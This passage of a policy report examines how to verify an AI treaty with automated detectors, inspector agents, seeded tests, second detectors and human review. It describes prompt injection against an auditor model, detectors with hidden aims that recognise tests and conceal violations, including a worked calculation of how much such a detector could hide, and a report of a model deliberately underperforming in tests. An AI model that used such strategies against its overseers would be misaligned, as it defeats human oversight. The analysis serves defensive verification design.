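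The formula assumes that a check always detects a breach if one is present. If each check caught only 90% of breaches, as the detector in the worked example does, 300 checks would still have a 93% chance of finding at least one, provided the misses were independent. They would not be independent if the violator had found a disguise that worked on the software every time.

The chosen data then go into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, connected to the outside only by a few controlled links. There are at least three computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each checks that the data match the hashes and then repeats the declared computation. Fast AI chips that neither state trusts can do the heavy computation, because the computer controlling them sends them the inputs but not the result that the inspected state declared, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy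 that result.

To get exactly the same result, the computers need a record of details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together, since these affect how the chips round numbers. The computers then screen the work for violations and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the computers release nothing and people investigate.

If they agree, both states receive a disclosure in a fixed format. If none of the data is suspicious, the disclosure might list only the hashes that the inspecting state picked. Otherwise, it could also show which of those hashes belong to suspicious data. Engineers have built similar systems for inspecting nuclear warheads. These systems analyse secret radiation readings and show inspectors only "go" or "no go".

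The process can also stop early. If the inspected state cannot produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If a re-run gives a different result, people have to find out whether the log is false or the equipment failed. A computer could also be rigged to leak one bit of information by failing, so the two states would agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate.

### Inspector agents

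A simple program can do much of this, such as checking whether a model is on an approved list. Deciding whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, takes judgement. For this, Cankaya suggests inspector agents, which are AI systems that read the captured records inside the isolated computers. In a prototype by Hausenloy and Li, the language model Claude read measurements such as power use, memory and temperature, and returned a verdict, its confidence and the signals it had relied on. They demonstrated it on two tasks, telling training from ordinary use and estimating the monitored model's size.

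Cankaya lists several unsolved problems with inspector agents. The agents have to withstand deliberate deception, including instructions hidden in the data they read, without raising too many false alarms. It is also unclear whether they will improve as fast as the systems they inspect. But people can run newer agents on old records, so a violator has to fool future software as well as today's.

An inspector agent is a detector in this report's sense, and people can check less of its work than it may seem. Officials of the inspecting state can confirm that the hashes match, that the re-runs succeeded and that three separate computers reached the same verdict. They cannot read the records that led the agent to suspect a breach, because the isolated computers exist to keep those records private. Until the inspected state discloses more, the agent's judgement about the purpose of the work is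 near the bottom of the ranking.

Cankaya accepts that the two states would need an agreed procedure for widening disclosure in stages, but does not specify one. Under the invented agreement, most reports are false alarms, so wider disclosure would mostly affect those who had done nothing wrong. Each false alarm that led to it would reveal secrets as well as take up investigators' time.

No one has yet built the whole system. It would need guards, cameras and sensors to ensure that nothing crosses the boundary except through a tap, because work that bypasses the taps leaves no hash to challenge. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but these figures are targets, not estimates. The design also suits ordinary use better than training, which is what the invented agreement covers. To monitor a training run, the taps would have to surround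 all the chips involved, which may be a whole cluster, or copy the very fast traffic between them.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also expect that a determined state could get around chip features, network taps and power sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They suggest adding whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which states could use much sooner. The value of these sources depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Testimony from an engineer who worked on a hidden run would also be independent of the detector.

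Baker and colleagues also warn about verification tools that can be used for enforcement as well. A chip feature that logs forbidden work and can also shut the chip down would be an example. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### A language model as witness

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes another way to get a judgement about private material without revealing it. A language model, called the auditor, reads the material inside a trusted execution environment. This hardware encrypts its memory to keep even the machine's owner from reading it, and signs a statement of which program it is running. An outside party sends questions and receives one of four answers to each: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits.

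Before the audit, the owner of the material signs a list with a hash of every file. The auditor can list, search or read the files, and it stops if a file does not match its hash. The system adds each request and reply to a chain of hashes in which every link depends on the one before, and both sides sign the chain as it grows. Neither side can later change the record of what the auditor saw without breaking the chain.

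Rowstron tested the idea on 21 published computer science papers whose public code the auditing system treated as private. The system answered five questions about each paper, and an audit took 20 to 85 minutes. The first two were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the published results. The system gave the expected "yes" in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron looked at the other five and thought the system was right. When he paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers became "no".

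The wrong papers were an easy test, because a violator would offer a nearly true description. A trial on Rowstron's own project is more relevant. His draft described limits on the number of questions, but he had not yet programmed those limits, and the system detected that they were missing.

The other three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete and tested, so swapping the papers should not have affected the answers. But 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed when Rowstron did this. His figure of less than 20% is correct only for all 105 answers, including the 42 about the paper. He thinks the changes came in borderline cases. Even so, a state would be very unlikely to accept an accusation that had a fair chance of changing the next day.

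For comparison, Rowstron gave a coding assistant full access to the same material. The assistant agreed with all the auditor's answers to the first two questions but disputed the answers, or the reasons for them, in 11 other cases. In one, the auditor had called a project complete and tested, but the assistant found that the source files were empty shells. The assistant used the same model as the auditor, so the comparison would not reveal errors that both made, and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

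Instructions hidden in the files could also mislead the auditor. For example, a state could add a comment to its code that tells the auditor to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron concedes that he cannot prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files. He relies instead on the permanent proof that such an attempt would leave, since the owner froze the files before the audit and signed the chain of hashes. The outside party can also ask the auditor whether the files contain such instructions, but an instruction that works might corrupt that answer too.

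This defence is weak for a treaty because the system encrypts the full record, including the auditor's reasoning, so that only the owner of the code can open it. A court could order a company to open the record, but no court could easily force a great power to. The agreement would have to oblige states to open the record when challenged, or to deposit the key with a third party beforehand. Even then, the signatures prove only which files the model read and what it answered, and people still have to judge whether the answer was right.

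Rowstron only imitated the protected hardware in these tests, and the model ran on a commercial provider's servers. A smaller model could run inside the hardware, but it would be a weaker auditor. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) have since used real protected hardware in *Double Blind Evals*, where both the model and the test questions had to stay secret. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from the industry consortium MLCommons, which had never run them on any model.

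The setup was meant to let evaluators test the model without obtaining a copy of it or showing Google the questions. The evaluators still had to trust the chip makers and the cloud company not to collude against them. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that verified the hardware. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code because some of it was proprietary. The evaluating organisation knew this and accepted it.

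Such terms may be reasonable for a safety test between partners, but a Chinese inspectorate could hardly accept them at an American data centre, where the chip designers and the cloud company would also be American. For this reason, Cankaya does not rely on protected hardware and instead has each state use its own computers and compare the results.

### Evidence against secrecy

Daley calls the goal of these designs "filterability". A monitoring channel is filterable if it can separate the claim about compliance from everything else an inspector might learn, and if the inspected state can verify what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they were not meant to see would not be enough.

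Even narrow answers can reveal a lot when someone collects them over time. Daley points out that a series of simple compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. An intelligence agency could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. The inspected state also has to consider what better AI will extract from the same data in ten years.

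*Agentic Witnessing* limits each session to 80 bits of information, which Rowstron argues is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit secret key. That is true of one session, but an inspecting state that held a session every month and used each of its 40 questions to ask for one bit of the key would have the whole key in seven months. Rowstron mentions a simple remedy, which is to let the inspected state approve each question in advance. This would protect the key, but it would also let a violator refuse any question that might reveal the violation.

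Cankaya's design also limits the damage, by having the inspecting state store only hashes and short disclosures. A future AI cannot recover the original data from a hash, but the number of hashes might still show how busy the data centre is.

Daley expects the need for evidence and the need for secrecy to conflict repeatedly. A state that fears spying restricts what it shares, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI may not break this cycle, and could make an agreement harder to reach, because the analysis that finds a hidden run can also find secrets.

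This argument is persuasive about unlimited access to raw data, but less so about a detector whose outputs the inspected state can see and count. Daley himself regards it as conjecture whether anyone can make the monitoring of AI chips filterable against a determined state. He recommends testing how much each mechanism leaks under repeated questions and in combination with other data, limiting how long inspectors keep what they collect, and giving the inspected state records of how they handled it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a statement about secret data without revealing the data, might one day replace the isolated computers, but they are slow. In a test that Cankaya cites, one such proof took over 13 minutes on a powerful chip for a single pass through a fairly small model. Daley also notes that a proof cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

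### Training models to give answers that people can check

Developers could also train a detector to present its findings in a way that is easier to check. Much of the research on this grew out of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it, then decides whether to accept it. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a training game with school mathematics problems. A small model learned to judge solutions. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the small model would accept and, in another role, wrong solutions that would fool it. The correct solutions became easier for people to check.

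However, models trained in this way solved fewer problems than models trained only to be right, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. A detector trained this way could produce clearer reports but miss more violations. To avoid the loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training a solver purely for accuracy, then training a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer.

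A treaty detector could use the same division, with one system searching for violations and another setting out the evidence. The second system's account would only have to prove the violation. It could differ from how the first system reached its conclusion, just as the user of a certifying algorithm doesn't need to know how the program found an odd cycle.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares several later approaches, including the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a fixed verifier written by people questions the model about every answer it gives. The protection against wrong answers has to hold for every possible prover, however deceptive, but the model's ability to prove its right answers holds only on average over typical questions. A detector built this way could be hostile and still be unable to get many false accusations past the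 verifier. But it might fail to prove a real violation of an unusual kind, which is the kind a careful violator would choose.

The verifier in that work is a program that never misapplies its own rules. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces it with a person who questions a finished model and may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and it sets a separate limit on each error. A deciding body is more like this person than like the program. However, mathematics has settled rules for what counts as a proof. Before anyone could train a detector to prove that a hidden training run took place, the states would have to agree on what would prove it, for example matching hashes, a successful re-run and a count of the chips.

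## Violations the machine does not report

The detector in the worked example misses one violation in ten, or 0.4 a year. People have no report of these to check, so they need other ways to find out how many the detector misses and why.

A detector may fail to report a violation because the evidence never reached it. If a data centre routes some of its work around the network taps, or its power meter is too coarse, even perfect software would miss the violation. In other cases, the records may show the violation but the software may misread them, for instance by mistaking a training run split into many short jobs for ordinary use. The detector may also recognise the violation and leave it out of its report, either because a hacker or one of its builders made it favour one state, or because training gave it aims that a report would hinder.

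Weak sensors and honest errors produce misses wherever a case is hard, whichever state is involved. A partial detector misses exactly the violations that matter to the state it favours, and it may work perfectly whenever it expects a check. Each remedy therefore works better against some causes than others:

| Cause of silence | Seeded tests | A second detector | Random inspection by people |
|---|---|---|---|
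| Weak sensors | Work only if testers stage the violation on real equipment | Works only if it has its own sensors | Works at the sites people visit |
| Honest error | Work for the kinds of violation that testers stage | Works if it makes different errors | Works at the sites people visit |
| Partiality or hidden aims | Work only if the detector cannot recognise a test | Works if it does not share the bias | Works if the detector cannot predict the visits |

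### Seeded tests

Since 1997 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has used prepared samples to decide which laboratories may analyse real ones. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. An approved laboratory adds between four and nine chemicals related to chemical weapons to samples such as soil, water or an extract from a wiped surface. It sends these to the other laboratories together with clean samples for comparison. The samples can be difficult to analyse; in a test in 2000, the soil contained a lot of fuel oil, which interfered. The laboratories have 15 days to identify the added chemicals, and they must support each finding with at least two methods of analysis. Another approved laboratory then evaluates their reports.

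Under OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory loses one point for missing a chemical but fails the test for reporting one that was never there. This protects states from false accusations, but it also encourages laboratories to leave out chemicals they are unsure about. Scoring an AI that detects treaty violations the same way would reward it for not reporting violations when it is in doubt.

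For the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants correctly identified all seven chemicals with enough supporting data, eight identified six, and five did worse. One laboratory reported all seven but scored nothing because its data did not adequately support any of them. A laboratory is eligible for real samples only if it earned three A grades, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) reports that 29 laboratories in 24 states held this status in March 2026, four of them temporarily suspended.

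These tests measure skill but provide little evidence of honesty, because the participants know they are being tested. The OPCW announces each test beforehand and has published a tentative schedule for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025). Lawrence Livermore National Lab's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* explains that test samples used to come in pairs, with the clean one marked, whereas a real case would arrive as three unmarked containers. Slides from 2026 by Atas show that test sets now have three parts as well. But a laboratory that meant to hide a real finding could still do excellent work in every announced test.

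If a treaty detector reports every violation that testers stage, they can calculate an upper limit on its miss rate. A detector with a true miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of reporting all *n* staged violations. With a miss rate of 5% and 60 tests, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if the detector reports all 60, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 5% of such violations. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 tests without a miss. When there are no misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If the detector misses one staged violation, the testers need 93 tests instead of about 60 to establish the 5% limit.

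Sixty tests a year would almost certainly expose the weakness of the detector in the worked example, which misses 10% of violations and so would have only a 0.2% chance of passing them all. But there would then be 15 staged violations for every real one, and people would have roughly twice as many reports to handle.

Testers can easily stage a violation by inserting invented records into the data that the detector reads, but this tests only the software. Testing the sensors as well requires running a forbidden kind of job on real chips. The state that owns the chips would normally have to agree to this, so it would know about the test. The calculated limit also applies only to violations like the staged ones, and a violator will look for a disguise that the testers did not think of.

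### Detectors that recognise tests

The calculation holds only if the detector is as likely to report a real violation as a staged one. A detector that could always tell them apart could report all 60 staged violations and conceal every real one, and the testers would still put its miss rate below 5%.

Current language models can tell tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions each about whether a record came from a test. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. For each of the three companies that keep their models closed, the newest model scored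 highest in its family.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure the ability to tell tests from real use, not how often a model would wonder, unprompted, whether it was being tested, or act on its suspicion. The models also responded partly to style, since all of them tended to rate records produced by Claude models as more like real use.

A dishonest detector could make use of a score of 0.89 by concealing only the violations it was nearly sure were real. If it concealed every violation it judged more likely to be real than staged, it would soon conceal a staged one and fail. Suppose, for illustration, that its confidence that a violation is real follows one bell curve for tests and another of equal width for real cases, as far apart as a score of 0.89 implies. If it accepted a 1% risk of mistaking any given test for a real case, it could conceal about 28% of real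 violations and still have a 55% chance of passing all 60 tests.

A dishonest detector that accepted a 1% risk of being caught on each test would have a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. A more cautious one that accepted a 0.1% risk could conceal about 9% of real violations and would have a 74% chance of passing. The testers would then wrongly conclude that it missed less than 1% of violations. More tests force a dishonest detector to conceal less, but they do not give the same guarantee as they would for an honest one.

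Testers can also make their tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took records of AISI staff using a coding assistant, summarised the tasks and reran them in a simulated workplace. When three models were shown a real record and a simulated one, two did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the third was right 62% of the time. But the models could recognise scenarios designed to give them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The simulation worked best where the testers had real examples to copy, and treaty testers would have very few records of real violations, although they would have thousands of ordinary work.

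A detector may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on six models with 3,000 samples each. For every model, more than 93.9% of the samples contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. But a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could distinguish tests from real use. Testers with access to a detector's internals could use such a classifier to discount tests that the detector had probably recognised.

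They could also try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on Anthropic's other tests. Anthropic could not tell whether the model behaved worse when it believed a situation was real. Suspecting a test might instead be part of how it recognises misuse.

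Developers acknowledge that the problem affects their own safety tests. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model sometimes avoided detection in adversarial tests by deliberately underperforming.

### A second detector

States could run two detectors on every data centre and investigate whenever either one reports a violation. If each detector misses 10% of violations and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. In the worked example, the two would miss one violation every 25 years, whereas a single detector would miss one every two and a half years. However, people would have to investigate up to twice as many false alarms.

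The benefit of a second detector shrinks quickly if both detectors tend to miss the same violations. For two detectors with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their misses, the chance that both miss a violation is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, so the second detector would catch fewer than half of the violations the first one missed.

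Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

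The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the versions had failed independently, at the same individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together in fewer than 130 cases.

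Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people who work on them separately may still get them wrong in the same way. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. The shared mistakes did not come from an unclear specification or from students copying one another, and versions from both universities had faults in common.

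Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one fairly small program, and that using several versions might still help, though less than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their programs would do little to reduce shared failures. The question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

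Different language models make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%.

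Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for states that plan to pair the two best detectors available. However, the 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The formula above depends on how often both are wrong at once, so the 60% cannot be used as the correlation in it. The study also predates the latest models.

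Laboratories run by people in different countries can miss the same chemicals. In the proficiency test that ended in March 2025, 16 of the 23 regular participants that submitted reports on time failed to report the same chemical, according to OPCW (2025). Ten laboratories, all among those 16, missed another chemical. If the two misses had been unrelated, only about seven laboratories would have missed both.

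To show with seeded tests that two detectors together miss less than 1% of violations, the states would need 299 tests without a joint miss, as many as for a single detector. They could use fewer only by assuming that the detectors' misses are independent, which is the assumption in doubt. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software on which lives depend, where failures have to be extremely rare.

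A second detector is most useful for guarding against bias toward one state. If each rival state builds its own, a hacker who wants to hide a violation has to corrupt both, and neither state has a reason to protect the other. This protection is weaker if both states start from the same openly available model, because both detectors could then have the same hidden aims or planted weakness. Two detectors that read the same faulty power meter will also miss the same violations, however different their software is.

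### Random inspection by people

People can also inspect data centres that the detector has cleared. They should choose the sites at random after the detector has submitted its verdicts. Otherwise, the detector might be able to tell in advance which sites they would visit, and could report truthfully on those while hiding violations at others.

Suppose each state in the worked example has 200 data centres, and inspectors visit 20 of them per state every year and go through a full year of records. Even if their inspections were perfect, they would find one of the violations the detector occasionally misses about once in 25 years. Such visits are therefore a poor way to catch isolated violations.

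Random visits work much better against widespread concealment than against isolated cases. If the detector were hiding violations at 40 of one state's 200 data centres, 20 random visits would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those sites. If it were hiding a violation at a single site, the chance would be 10%. A detector that favoured one state could therefore conceal a few violations without being caught, but it probably could not keep concealing large numbers of them year after year.

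The cost depends heavily on whom the states employ. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 for international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, and $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who develop advanced AI. If each of the 40 visits took four people two weeks, the work would occupy about seven full-time staff. Their salaries would total $0.6 million to $0.9 million a year at the inspectors' rates, or $3.5 million to $21 million at the engineers' rates. Travel, equipment and disruption to the data centres would add to the cost.

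The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. At the same rate, the 400 data centres would require roughly 900 verification activities a year. Access may be a bigger obstacle than money, because states limit inspections for fear of spying. Random visits to declared data centres also cannot find a secret one.

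### Who should run the detectors

Past agreements offer some guidance on whether each state should run its own detector or both should rely on a joint body. Two teams at an April 2026 workshop used a database from Uppsala University in Sweden that covers 99 arrangements for verifying compliance between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 agreements in the data, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33.

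In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements among more parties, they inspected each other in 53% of arrangements, a body created by the treaty inspected them in 26%, and an existing outside body did so in 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest the difference arises because two states can manage mutual inspections, but a large group would struggle to coordinate hundreds of them. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

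Chennery and colleagues also looked at challenge verifications, which a party can request when it suspects a violation. International bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 such arrangements, but for only 21% of all arrangements. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credible institutions matter most when relations are hostile. They may be right, but 13 is a small number, and the figures cover who was to inspect, not how many violations anyone found or missed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They therefore propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

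The invented agreement has only two parties, so precedent favours letting each run its own detector. Separate detectors also make it less likely that violations will deliberately go unreported, since each state wants to know about the other's. A state may exaggerate the other's violations, but the accused state can demand checkable evidence. If both relied on one joint detector, whoever corrupted it could hide violations from both governments. However, a government can withhold its own detector's findings, perhaps because it is negotiating a trade deal. In a larger agreement, most members could not afford a good detector and would depend on what the great powers chose to tell them.

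The states could combine the two approaches. Each would run its own detector on the same authenticated records, and a joint body would receive both sets of verdicts, stage the tests and choose inspections at random. The OPCW's laboratory network already works somewhat like this. Its approved laboratories belong to individual states, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran, but all take the same tests, and the OPCW decides which receive real samples. The joint body would have to keep its list of staged violations secret from both governments, because either could use the list to set its own detector to report them.

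## How people judge a machine's report

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, already has a monitoring system in which software reports events and people judge them. Since 1996, 187 states have signed the treaty, but it will enter into force only when all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission in Vienna (CTBTO) is building and running the monitoring network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321.

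Most stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. The others sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also sample it for radioactive gases. At the International Data Centre in Vienna, software picks out signals and groups those that could have a common source into events, each with an estimated place, time and magnitude. Analysts then review this list, deleting events they believe never happened, correcting others, and adding some the software missed.

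Governments, rather than the analysts, decide whether anyone broke the treaty. According to the treaty text in Justice Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation*, the data centre's products do not settle what an event was, and the member states make that final judgement themselves. The data centre screens out only events that look natural or like ordinary human activity, leaving governments to interpret the rest, and it gives a figure for how well each event meets the screening criteria.

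All parties have a right to the same data, raw and processed, so any government can repeat the analysis. This right is of little use to a government with nobody who can read a seismic record. The CTBTO therefore helps states set up national data centres, and 17 states have established or re-established one since 2022.

### Errors in the automatic lists

The automatic lists contain many mistakes. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) examined data in which analysts later rejected more than 58% of the events that the software had formed. Most of the rejected events never took place, and the software had formed them by combining unrelated signals from distant stations. They were not false accusations of nuclear testing, since even most genuine events are earthquakes.

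Analysts recognise many false events because stations that should have detected them recorded nothing. Suppose the software links weak signals at three distant stations to an explosion in a desert. If a sensitive station much closer to the desert was working normally and recorded nothing, the explosion probably never happened. The software misses this evidence because it considers only the stations that detected something.

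Cohen and colleagues, two of whom work at Israel's national data centre, turned the analysts' reasoning into a set of scores. A physical model predicts which stations should detect an event of a given size and place, and what they should record. The scores measure how far the observed pattern differs from the prediction, and a simple classifier combines them. An analyst can see why an event fits badly, for instance because too many nearby stations detected nothing. The method is meant to reduce the analysts' workload by screening events. But it learned from the analysts' decisions, so it may also have learned their mistakes.

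Analysts make mistakes, and it is hard to say how many. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) notes that the quality of the signals analysts add by hand depends only on their experience and their task of not missing events of concern. It argues that the database should exclude signals without a measured strength relative to the background noise. In *Global Seismic Monitoring as Probabilistic Inference* (2010), Arora, Russell and colleagues reported that a new program, NET-VISA, found events the analysts had missed.

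NET-VISA starts from a statistical model of where events occur, how their signals travel, and how often each station misses a real signal or reports a false one. It searches for the list of events that best explains everything the network did and did not record. According to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), it misses 60% fewer events than the software in use at the time, or about 12 for every 30 the old software missed.

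In 2025 the commission's working group on verification approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for the analysts' review. The 2017 paper had already described the program as the proposed replacement, so approval took at least eight years. Keeping the analysts' review seems wise, because a model that rates events as more likely where they have happened before could require too much evidence for a weak event in a quiet region if its designers gave past patterns too much weight. A secret test in such a region would be especially important to find.

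### What a human check adds

More than half of the events in the automatic seismic lists are false, but the detector's reports in the worked example are much less reliable because violations are far rarer than earthquakes. Only 7% of the reports concern a real violation.

Suppose an investigator examines every report, confirms 95% of those that are true, and wrongly confirms 5% of those that are false. A second investigator with the same error rates then examines only the reports that the first one confirmed. If their errors are independent, an average year looks like this:

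| | Real violations | False alarms | Share of reports that are real | Share of all violations included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's reports | 3.6 | 48 | 7% | 90% |
| Confirmed once | 3.42 | 2.4 | 59% | 86% |
| Confirmed twice | 3.25 | 0.12 | 96% | 81% |

The improvement is so large because each check multiplies the odds that a report is true by 19. A true report has a 95% chance of passing a check, and a false one has a 5% chance. The detector's reports contain 3.6 real violations and 48 false alarms, so the odds start at 0.075 to 1. They rise to about 1.4 to 1 after the first check and 27 to 1 after the second.

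The second check adds little work, because only about six reports a year reach it. It rejects one real violation about every six years and prevents more than two wrong findings a year. This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong finding could lead to sanctions against a state that complied. A state that thinks a single undetected training run could be disastrous might prefer to keep investigating reports that pass only one check.

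Most of the gain from a second check disappears if the investigators make the same mistakes, as with paired detectors. If their decisions on reports of each kind had a correlation of 0.5, the second check would raise the share of real violations from 59% to only 73%. If the second investigator always agreed with the first, the share would stay at 59%. States should therefore choose a second investigator with different data and training, even if that person is slightly less accurate.

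How certain the deciding body should be before it punishes a state depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *w* be the harm of punishing an innocent state and *m* the harm of letting a violation go unpunished. If the probability of a violation is *p*, punishing causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*w*, and not punishing causes *pm*. Punishing is better when *p* is greater than *w*/(*w* + *m*). If a wrongful punishment is four times as harmful as an unpunished violation, the threshold is 80%. A report confirmed once would then justify further investigation but not punishment, while a second confirmation would raise the probability of a violation above the threshold.

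Investigators can estimate *p*, but they cannot determine *w* and *m*, which are political judgements. Daley describes a dispute over whether a state could hide a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as unacceptable. Supporters emphasised the difficulty of evasion and the consequences of being caught.

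Governments could argue about a detector's report in the same way, with the accused state's friends demanding near certainty and its rivals accepting much less. The two states should therefore agree on a threshold before they know whom the first report will accuse. Daley recommends testing technical doubts with threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both states trust could keep sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Similar trials could measure the investigators' error rates, which are only assumed in the table.

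### Whether people really check

The calculation also assumes that investigators examine every report. People may instead accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. If the first investigator accepted a random fifth of the reports without checking them, and checked the rest as before, the number of false alarms confirmed each year would rise from 2.4 to about 11.5. The share of confirmed reports that are real would fall from 59% to 23%.

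Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and describing the adviser as highly competent also made a difference.

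The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to professional inspectors, who have more time and can consult colleagues. The results are still a reason not to assume that a short introduction to the detector will make officials critical of it. Diplomats on a deciding body may well have just the level of knowledge that led participants to rely on AI too much.

Courts are supposed to examine evidence more carefully than people in an experiment, but they failed to do so in the British Post Office case. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to the system. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024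 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute.

Horizon's figures passed through many people, including auditors, investigators, prosecution lawyers and judges, before they led to a conviction. Most of these people started from the same figures and assumed they were right, so they did not provide several independent checks.

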